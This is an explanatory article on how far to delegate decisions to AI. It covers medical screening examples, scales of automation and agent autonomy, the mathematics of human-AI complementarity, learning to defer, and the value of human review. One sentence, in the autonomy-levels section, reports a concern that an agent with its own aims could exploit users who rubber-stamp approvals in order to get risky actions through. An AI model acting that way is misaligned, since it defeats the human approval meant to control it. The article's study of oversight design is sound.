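# How far humans should delegate decisions to AI: joint human-AI decision-making and human oversight

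## What a joint human-AI decision system is

In a joint human-AI decision system, a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision. Doctors, judges, recruiters, loan officers and programmers all work with such systems today. Some consult the AI and then decide for themselves, some approve what it proposes, and some hear about its decisions only afterwards. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision, or part of one, that a person would otherwise make. People were debating how much to delegate to machines and formulas before modern AI existed. Psychologists argued in the 1950s over whether a formula should replace a clinician's judgment, and engineers drew up a scale of automation for undersea robots in the 1970s. Researchers and regulators still use ideas from this work.

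### One scan, four arrangements

In breast cancer screening, for example, a woman without symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and someone must decide whether the image is normal or she should have more tests. In Europe, the standard is for two radiologists to read each image, according to the industry news site MedTech Dive.

The AI can advise a human who makes the decision. MammoScreen 4, a program for reading mammograms, points out possible cancers, and the radiologist accepts or rejects its findings. A product summary on a site run by the consultancy Innolitics calls the output complementary information and the medical professional "the sole decision-maker".

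The AI can instead produce the decision and wait for a person to approve it. *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough designation for AI radiology report drafting tool* (Iversen, 2026) describes First Read, an Aidoc tool that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports for clinicians to review and approve. Advice and approval both keep a *human in the loop*, which means that no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With advice, the radiologist starts from the image with some marks on it, whereas with approval they start from a report the AI has already drafted.

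In the next arrangement, called *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's article *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Every other scan goes to at least one radiologist under a *deferral* rule, by which the AI passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Vara says around 97% of mammograms are normal, so the AI could in principle do a large part of the work.

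In Vara's system, monitoring software tracks each site's cancer detection rate, recall rate and hardware, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the figures leave set limits. A hospital can therefore take back all its scans, but nobody can intervene on one woman's scan, because nobody sees it. From her side, the AI has decided alone. Vara still calls this arrangement "on the loop". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, sets a more demanding standard, under which at least one human operator actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It is debatable whether statistical monitoring of a site meets that standard.

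Finally, the AI can decide alone. IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, if the images are good enough, the system recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. No clinician needs to interpret the image. But only this step is delegated, since a patient with a positive result goes on to a specialist who makes the diagnosis.

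Evidence about one arrangement of humans and AI does not necessarily apply to another. Vara's main supporting study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support, against 5.7 without. But The Next Web pointed out that PRAIM tested radiologists who read with AI support and chose when to use it. The study did not test an AI that closes cases without a radiologist reading them.

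Suppose that a radiologist alone reads 90 of every 100 difficult scans correctly, the AI alone reads 94, and the two together read 92. The radiologist does better with the AI than without it, which is called *augmentation*. But the AI does better alone, so the pair falls short of *complementarity*, in which the person and AI together outperform either one alone. A headline that AI helps doctors can therefore be true even when the pair does worse than the AI alone. Whether a pair can achieve complementarity depends partly on *error correlation*, the degree to which the two tend to be wrong on the same scans. A radiologist who misses the same tumours as the AI adds nothing on those cases.

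The radiologist *overrides* the AI by rejecting its output and substituting another judgment. People can make mistakes both by following an AI and by overriding it. *Automation bias* is following an AI's wrong output even though one's own judgment or the evidence pointed to the right answer. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an AI's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

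A radiologist who signs every AI-drafted report within seconds keeps *formal authority*, the official right to decide, but the software has *real authority*, the actual control over what the report says. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people nominally make under the influence of a system's recommendation. It says operators may not use their power to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be correct. When operators rely heavily on a system, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly.

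### Partnership or replacement

Two early works set out rival expectations of what machines would do to human judgment. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, expected a partnership. He compared it to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work needed to prepare for a decision.

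Licklider acknowledged that his evidence was slight. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. In one case he spent several hours calculating so that he could compare six experiments, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. One scientist's record proves little about decisions in general, but it explains why he thought people and computers would complement each other so well.

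Licklider also assigned people the very improbable situations, for which the computer has no routine. He noted that each is rare but that their combined probability is often too large to neglect. He left diagnosis and pattern recognition mainly to people, with the computer in a clearly secondary role. That part of the division has not lasted, since Vara's customers can now delegate reading mammograms, which is a pattern recognition task.

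Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking alone by 1980, which left about 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also described a less attractive joint system, which results when an attempt at full automation falls short. The people who remain in it are there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever engineers could not automate.

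In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published evidence that pointed towards replacing expert judgement with statistical rules. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of combining the same information about a person, such as test scores and life history, into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information informally, while the statistical or mechanical method uses a fixed rule or equation. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the statistical forecasts were about as good as the expert's or better.

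Later studies mostly had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the research on human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock summarises in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

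A large share of these contests were therefore close to ties. A tie still favours the rule in practice, because an equation costs almost nothing to apply and an expert's time is expensive. But the advantage is modest, and the rules were far simpler than present AI systems, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about the gap between a radiologist and a current model. The contests also don't show how well an expert and a rule would do together.

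Meehl himself described a case in which a person should override an equation's prediction. The equation predicts, with high probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to have shown up in the data, but anyone can see that the prediction no longer holds. In screening, a similar case might be a radiologist who knows that a recent biopsy left a scar, while the AI has only the image and misclassifies the scar as a tumour.

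The override is safe because the fact is well established, it is not among the rule's inputs, and its effect on the outcome is nearly certain. A vague feeling that this patient is different meets none of these conditions. On a yes-or-no question, every override either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one, so overriding improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a rule is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person overrides it in 20. Even if those 20 include all ten of the rule's errors, the total stays at 90 because the person also spoils ten right answers.

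Licklider and Meehl thus give people a similar job, handling the exceptions, though Meehl's results suggest that the job is small. It may also shrink, because an AI that reads the patient's record along with the image would have the information about the biopsy.

### Scales of automation

Between full human control and full automation there are many intermediate settings, and engineers have tried to put them in order. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle or arm. Human divers were reaching their limits in deep water and fully autonomous robots did not yet exist, so the practical problem was how to divide the work. In paraphrase, their ten levels run as follows:

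1. The person does the whole job and leaves the computer only to carry it out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. It works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. It selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
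7. It does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. It does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. It does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know.
10. It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

An AI that advises is at levels 2 to 4, and one that waits for approval is at level 5. At level 6, the human is on the loop in the strict sense, with time to prevent each action. From level 7 up, the machine acts alone, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out. Vara's triage does not notify a radiologist before it acts on a particular scan, so for any single patient it is at level 7 or above.

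A single scale does not distinguish between the parts of a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, later separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level of automation. A hospital might automate the analysis of a scan almost completely and leave the choice entirely to the doctor. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces the line from these scales through the levels of driving automation to the levels that researchers now propose for AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

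ARC adopts the scheme in Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | Control the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
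| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve or refuse, and set conditions in advance |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The approver resembles a human in the loop, but only for actions the agent asks them to approve. They have already delegated everything else to the agent, which may misjudge which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Feng and colleagues also worry that users at this level will start approving requests without reviewing them, and that an agent with its own aims could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

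The same term can mean different things in different papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes an earlier scale from Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI, which a person calls on for substantial help. In the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one do simple sums unattended. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats the allowed level of autonomy as the amount of accountability an organisation is willing to take on for an application, whatever the model can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether a person must approve an action is separate from whether anyone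 can undo it, so an approved action may still be irreversible.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. It recommends requiring approval at selected points, chosen by risk and reversibility, along with live monitoring and batch review. It also recommends relaxing the approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

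### What "optimal" can mean

Choosing among these arrangements requires a standard, and several are in use. The simplest, making the fewest errors, fails in breast cancer screening because cancer is rare among the women screened. Radiologists with AI support in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, so a program that labelled every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time and miss every cancer.

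A better standard is the lowest expected harm, which weights each kind of error by its consequences. In a hypothetical example, radiologists with AI advice and an AI alone each screen 1,000 women. The radiologists miss one cancer and recall 30 healthy women for needless tests. The AI misses two cancers and recalls ten healthy women. The AI makes fewer errors, 12 against 31, but the radiologists do less harm if one missed cancer is worse than 20 needless recalls. Applying this standard therefore requires someone to judge how bad each outcome is.

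Cost and speed can favor yet another arrangement. Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings, nearly all of them of normal breasts. In other settings, even a good decision is worthless if it comes too late. Licklider imagined a commander who gets the computer's advice a week later, when the battle is over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the right level of autonomy as the one at which expected harm and the cost of human review balance. One way to make this precise is to let H(a) be the expected harm at autonomy level a, and R(a) the cost of review, and to minimize H(a) + R(a). If harm rises with autonomy while the cost of review falls, the total is lowest where one more step of autonomy would add as much harm as it saves in review.

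That calculation assumes that human review prevents harm. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that review sometimes causes harm, for instance when the material is too complex for the user, who then introduces errors the agent would have avoided. In such cases, harm and the burden of review both fall as autonomy rises, so the highest level of autonomy is best by this standard.

The last standard counts legitimacy as part of what makes a decision good. On this view, a decision may have to come from someone with the right to make it, such as a licensed doctor, a judge or an elected official, even if another arrangement would be more accurate. The standards already conflict in radiology. *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancers,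 and that it could replace many radiologists and save a lot of money if the rules allowed it. Similarly, where national guidelines reserve the reading of mammograms for doctors, European screening programmes cannot use Vara's triage, whatever its error rate, until the people responsible for the guidelines change them.

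## The mathematics of when a person and an AI together beat either alone

Whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone depends mostly on how their disagreements are resolved. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state this as an exact condition and compare it with seven medical datasets. They report that in all seven, clinicians answered first, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

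### Eight patterns of right and wrong

The condition applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. Each case gets a three-digit code, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, in the order person, AI, final decision. The code 101 stands for a correct override, in which the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person's answer stood. The table shows how often each of the eight possible codes occurred in two of the datasets, one on knee MRI scans and one on growths in the bowel.

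| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The person mistakenly overrode the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person correctly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The person mistakenly switched to the AI's answer (automation bias) | 21 | 540 |
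| 101 | The person correctly overrode the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |

The AI's score is the total of the four codes with 1 in the middle, and the final decision's score is the total of the four codes that end in 1. Let each code stand for its number of cases. Subtracting the AI's score from the final score gives

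final − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

and the same subtraction for the person gives

final − person = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110).

On a yes-or-no question, if the person and the AI are both right or both wrong, they have given the same answer. The bracket (001 − 110) therefore covers only cases in which the final decision departed from a shared answer, and it is zero if there are none. In that case, the pair beats the AI if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones, and beats the person if correct switches outnumber mistaken ones.

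When the AI is more accurate than the person, complementarity holds exactly when overrides are right more often than wrong. Its higher accuracy means that 010 + 011 is greater than 100 + 101, so 011 − 100 is greater than 101 − 010. If correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones, correct switches to the AI must therefore outnumber mistaken ones too. Similarly, when the person is more accurate, complementarity holds exactly when switches to the AI are right more often than wrong. The proof does not depend on how the person or the AI reaches an answer.

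### Seven clinical datasets

In the knee study, radiologists read MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. Of the 1,548 decisions, the radiologists' first answers were right in 1,181 (76%), the AI was right in 1,242 (80%), and the final decisions were right in 1,196 (77%). This is augmentation without complementarity, because the radiologists got 15 more decisions right after the advice than before it, but 46 fewer than the AI alone.

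Most of that shortfall comes from overrides. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the AI, and they were right in 202 of those cases and wrong in 238. They kept it 91% of the time when it was right and 84% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two situations apart. The remaining ten decisions come from 12 cases in which the radiologist departed from an answer they had shared with the AI, 11 times for the worse.

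The endoscopists who classified bowel growths did this much better. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 64% of the time if it was right and only 23% of the time if it was wrong. They were more accurate than the AI to begin with, at 77% against 73%, so to beat both they had to make more correct switches than mistaken ones. They made 827 correct switches and 540 mistaken ones, and 80% of their final decisions were right.

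The bowel data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists viewed 504 video clips twice, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Each "final decision" was therefore a fresh look at the clip, which helps to explain why 418 decisions appear to depart from an answer the endoscopist and the AI shared. Endoscopists could also answer "Uncertain", so an endoscopist and the AI did not necessarily agree when both failed to give the right answer. The AI's advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and divided them by 1.85 when it was wrong. Some of the gain could be practice, since everyone did the session without AI first, although nobody received feedback in that session.

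The results for all seven datasets are as follows.

| Task | Person | AI | Final decision | Overrides, right / wrong | Switches, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
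| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

The final decision beat the person every time, but it beat the AI only in the three datasets where the person was already better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that clinicians overrode the AI too often. In the four datasets where the final decision did not beat the AI, clinicians rarely gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the knee study, for instance, they did this 21 times but mistakenly overrode the AI 238 times. A simpler explanation is that people who mostly keep their own answers and occasionally take good advice improve slightly, which is enough for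 complementarity only if they started ahead of the AI.

For three of the seven datasets, the sample sizes that Campagner and colleagues describe are too small for the number of decisions they count. Twelve radiologists reading 120 MRI cases would make 1,440 decisions, but the paper counts 1,548. Twenty-one readers and 20 heart traces (ECGs) would make 420, but it counts 840. Seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays would make 84, but it counts 288. The bowel-growth data do fit, with 10,580 decisions out of a possible 10,584. The other three datasets can't be checked because the paper gives only a combined total of 274 participants for them. The original report on the MRI and ECG studies, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), *Rams, hounds and white boxes*, gives 240 MRI cases and 44 ECG readers, which are enough for both totals, so the mistake there is probably in the newer paper's descriptions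 and not in its counts. The X-ray total remains unexplained, and the largest gain of the seven, from 79% to 88%, depends on it.

For cases where the final decision sometimes departs from a shared answer, Campagner and colleagues offer a more general theorem. It states that complementarity is equivalent to two inequalities:

101 − 010 > 110 − 001 and 011 − 100 > 110 − 001.

These are the two subtractions from earlier, rearranged. They hold for any pair that achieves complementarity because they restate what complementarity means. The theorem can guide a hospital to record who was right before and after each disagreement, but it cannot explain why one group of doctors overrides the AI well and another badly. The paper recommends training people on examples of AI errors and showing them where the AI is uncertain, but its seven datasets do not compare clinicians with and without such help.

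A hospital also learns these counts only after the truth is known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a doctor cannot tell from a past record of complementarity whom to believe about today's patient. They add that a pair can achieve complementarity and still perform badly if the person and the AI each do even worse alone, and that the measure ignores the size of the gain and the effort it took.

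### Why confidence is not enough

When a person and an AI disagree, going with whoever is more confident can lead to worse decisions, even if both judge their own confidence perfectly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each party gives a probability and that both are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the cases to which a party gives 90%, exactly 90% turn out positive.

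Their proof gives a method for building counterexamples. In a small one, 29 of 32 scans show a tumour, and each party answers "tumour" when it estimates the probability of a tumour to be above 50%.

| Number of scans | Truth | Person's probability of a tumour | AI's probability of a tumour | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Tumour | 90% | 100% | Tumour (right) |
| 2 | Tumour | 100% | 40% | Tumour (right) |
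| 3 | Healthy | 90% | 40% | Tumour (wrong) |

A rule that takes the more confident party's answer can do worse than either party alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose that, out of 32 scans, the person gives a 90% chance of a tumour to 30, of which 27 show one, and the AI gives a 40% chance to five, of which two show one. The same three healthy scans are in both groups. On those three, the rule takes the person's wrong answer, because 90% is further from 50% than 40% is. The person gets 29 of the 32 scans right, the AI gets 30 and the rule gets 29. Now add another 32 scans with the person's and the AI's estimates swapped. Over all 64, the person and the AI each get 59 right, and the rule gets 58.

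The theorem extends this to every fixed rule that converts the two probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging them. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it does worse than the less accurate party on some collection of cases. The only exception is that a calibrated party is safe to follow when it gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%; 95% is not enough. One workable arrangement is therefore to let one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg.

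Calibration holds only on average. The person's 90% is accurate over 30 scans, but none of the three to which the AI gives 40% shows a tumour. Someone with a record of both parties' past answers would notice that this combination always meant a healthy scan, and would get all 64 scans right. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require this kind of joint data, unless the two parties' errors are independent.

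This worst-case result does not show that such collections of cases are common, and it applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the goal is instead a probability with a small squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse party. But the theorem does mean we can't assume a doctor will benefit merely because the AI displays a calibrated probability next to each scan. Most experiments on human-AI pairs have found no complementarity.

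### Error correlation

Researchers can measure how independent a person's errors are from an AI's, but nobody can guarantee that they are independent. For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues collected 28,997 judgments from 145 people on 1,200 photographs distorted to four degrees. They also ran five image classifiers on the same pictures. The people and the classifiers assigned each picture one of 16 labels, such as "bear" or "oven", and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

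The model assumes that each party has an internal score for every label. The score of the true label is higher on average, by an amount *a* that measures the party's ability, and random noise of size σ blurs it. The noise of the two parties has a correlation ρ. A computer estimates these quantities from pictures whose labels it has, and then combines the two parties' answers to new pictures. In this model, the accuracy of a person (H) and a machine (M) together rises with

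r = (1/σ) × √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²)].

If two parties are equally able, with *a* and σ both equal to 1, each alone has r = 1. Together they reach an r of 1.41 if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.20 if the correlation is 0.4, and 1.08 if it is 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. A person who wants a second opinion therefore gains more from an equally able machine than from another person.

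The advantage shrinks as the person and the classifier become less equal in ability. With those correlations, a classifier needs nearly 80% of the person's ability to be as useful as a second person. For the same reason, a person paired with a much better classifier adds less than a second classifier would. Steyvers and colleagues call a human-AI pair complementary only if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, and they found that this happens only when the person's and the machine's accuracies are within a fairly narrow range of each other.

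The comparison with the better party alone is more favourable. Suppose that the weaker party has a fraction *m* of the stronger party's ability, and set the stronger party's r to 1. The formula then simplifies to

r² − 1 = (m − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²)

which is never negative. With m = 0.8, the pair reaches an r of 1.09 if the correlation is 0.4, but only 1.01 if it is 0.7. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the computer has learned the abilities and the correlation from cases with known answers. But the model also assumes bell-shaped noise and treats all the people as equally able, and it leaves the combining to a formula. A radiologist who glances at the AI's answer and decides has no such formula.

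Error correlation differed across the clinical datasets. If the radiologists and the AI in the knee study had erred independently, both would have been wrong in about 73 of the 1,548 decisions. Both were wrong in 83, so their errors were close to independent. For bowel growths, independent errors would have produced about 663 shared errors in 10,580 decisions, but there were 1,371. Someone who always picked the right answer when either party had it would have scored 95% on the knee scans and 87% on the bowel growths. The knee pair had more to gain from working together, but it still did worse than its AI. To benefit from low error correlation, people have to choose well between the two answers.

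Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses the perfect referee as the benchmark. He proves that no arrangement that picks one of the two answers in each case can beat it, which is true almost by definition, since the referee already makes every such choice correctly. The benchmark measures wasted potential well, but it is too strict a test of whether to use a system, because no hospital has such a referee.

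Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to language models in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They replaced the Bayesian model with a simple regression that weights each party's answer by its confidence. Experts and language models had to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience study from a version with altered results. The models were somewhat more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of models. This advantage disappeared without the confidence ratings. The researchers used versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and deliberately avoided the strongest models available because a vastly superior partner might leave the human nothing to add. Their result therefore supports pairing people with slightly better machines, but it is weak evidence about today's far more capable models.

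### Learning to defer

Under the simplest deferral rule, the AI hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is low. The meeting report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

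A confidence threshold does not account for how good the person is. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of an AI that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and therefore passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should keep them despite its uncertainty. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the AI to minimise the errors of the whole system, including the person's. They proved that the older approach, in which each deferral carries a fixed penalty, is the special case where the person does equally well on every case.

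Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that makes the fewest errors when dividing cases between a person and an AI. The person gets a case if their probability of being right on cases like it is at least as high as the probability that the AI's best guess is right. A case therefore goes to the person if the AI has a 97% chance of being right and the person 99%, but stays with the AI if the chances are 60% and 55%, even though the AI is much less certain in the second case. If the rule also accounts for the person's time, the person's probability must exceed the AI's by some margin.

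Suppose a clinic has 100 scans, half of dense breast tissue and half of fatty tissue. The AI gets 35 of the 50 dense scans right and 47 of the 50 fatty ones, for a total of 82. A radiologist gets 45 and 43 right, for a total of 88. Sending the dense scans to the radiologist and the fatty ones to the AI gives 45 + 47 = 92, which beats both because each is better on one type of scan. Donahue and colleagues, whose work Ferrario summarises, proved that such a gain is impossible if one party is at least as good on every type of case, provided that the combined system's error rate on each type lies between the person's and the AI's.

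The AI that works best with a person may be worse on its own. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier for two groups of cases, one of which the person already handles perfectly. If engineers train the classifier on everything, it fits neither group well. If they train it together with the rule that decides which cases go to the person, it can specialise in the group where the person is weak. In 200 simulated trials of a similar setup, joint training beat a method that trained the classifier separately by 6.4 percentage points on average.

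The gains on real images were smaller. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical human, who was right 95.2% of the time, by sampling from the labels crowd workers had given to small photographs. With joint training, the system kept 52% of the images for the AI, which got 99.2% of them right, and overall accuracy was 96.3%. Training the classifier separately left 79% of the images to the AI and gave an overall accuracy of 95.1%, about the same as the person alone.

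A deferral system can be less fair than either of its parts, so testing the parts separately doesn't show whether the whole is fair. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier and a simulated moderator screened tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They measured bias by how much the rate of wrongful flags differed between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for the moderator alone, and 0.45 when a comparison of confidence decided which of them judged each tweet.

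The rule is optimal only if both probabilities are right, and engineers must estimate them from past cases with known answers and a sample of the person's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their commonly used training objective leads to the best rule when the AI can represent any rule. Real AIs are more limited, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that objectives of this family lack a guarantee for such AIs. Training might not find a flawless division of cases between the person and the AI, even if a limited AI could represent one.

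A more practical worry is that people change. Madras and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy on a given case stays the same whatever mix of cases they receive. But a radiologist who receives only the hard scans may tire, or lose practice on the easy ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is an example of early work on this problem, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who differ. Deferral also cuts off some of the data it needs. Once the AI keeps all the fatty-tissue scans, the clinic stops learning how well its radiologists would read them, unless it still sends the radiologists a random sample.

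## Models of who should have the final say

Having a person review an AI's decisions can increase the number of wrong decisions. Whether it does depends on how often the AI errs and how well the reviewer can tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that an AI decides yes-or-no cases and a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. Let p be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Each error in the final decisions costs L, and each review costs r. The reviewer corrects a fraction pc of all decisions and spoils a fraction (1 − p)w, so review pays when

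L × (pc − (1 − p)w) > r.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of an AI's errors but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but introduces 19 new ones, a net reduction of one error. At $5 per review, reviewing all 1,000 decisions costs $5,000, so review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than that.

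If the AI improves and errs in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer corrects 8 errors per 1,000 decisions but overturns almost 20 correct ones, so review adds about 12 errors. Review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 4.8%, because fewer than half of this reviewer's overrides are then right. A reviewer of a very accurate AI therefore has to be very reluctant to overturn it. If the reviewer still caught 40% of the errors but overturned only 0.2% of correct decisions, review would correct 8 errors and add about 2, preventing about 6 errors per 1,000 decisions.

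These calculations weight all errors equally. At the 2% error rate, the first reviewer still does more good than harm if the prevented errors are at least two and a half times as serious as the new ones.

The average catch rate can also be misleading when some errors are much more serious than others. Suppose that 2 of the AI's 20 errors do 100 units of harm each, while all other errors, including the reviewer's, do 1. A reviewer who catches 40% of each kind prevents about 87 units of harm and causes about 20 through their own errors. A reviewer who catches eight minor errors and neither serious one has the same 40% catch rate, but prevents only 8 units of harm and also causes about 20.

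The value of human review also depends on whether errors can be reversed. Suppose that an error costs $10,000 if it stands, but that someone later notices 90% of errors and reverses them for $100 each. The average error then costs $1,090. Preventing one error per 1,000 decisions is worth $10 per decision if errors are permanent, but only about $1 if 90% are reversed, so a $5 review that prevents this many errors pays for itself only in the first case. Like the Singapore Consensus, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends choosing where people check based on risk and reversibility. It also recommends checks where uncertainty is high or the action affects people other than the user. It points out that without step-by-step approval, someone still has to set the agent's limits beforehand, then validate the result and repair any damage afterwards.

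### Formal and real authority

The right to overturn a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know enough to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study this problem in human organisations. They model a boss and a subordinate who choose among projects, some of them disastrous. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability through effort, which both dislike. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree.

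If the boss keeps formal authority, her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

When the boss is informed, she picks the option she prefers. When only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because rejecting it would gain her nothing and choosing blindly could be disastrous. If the boss is informed with probability E = 0.3 and the subordinate with probability e = 0.8, he in effect makes 56% of the decisions, although she has the final say on all of them.

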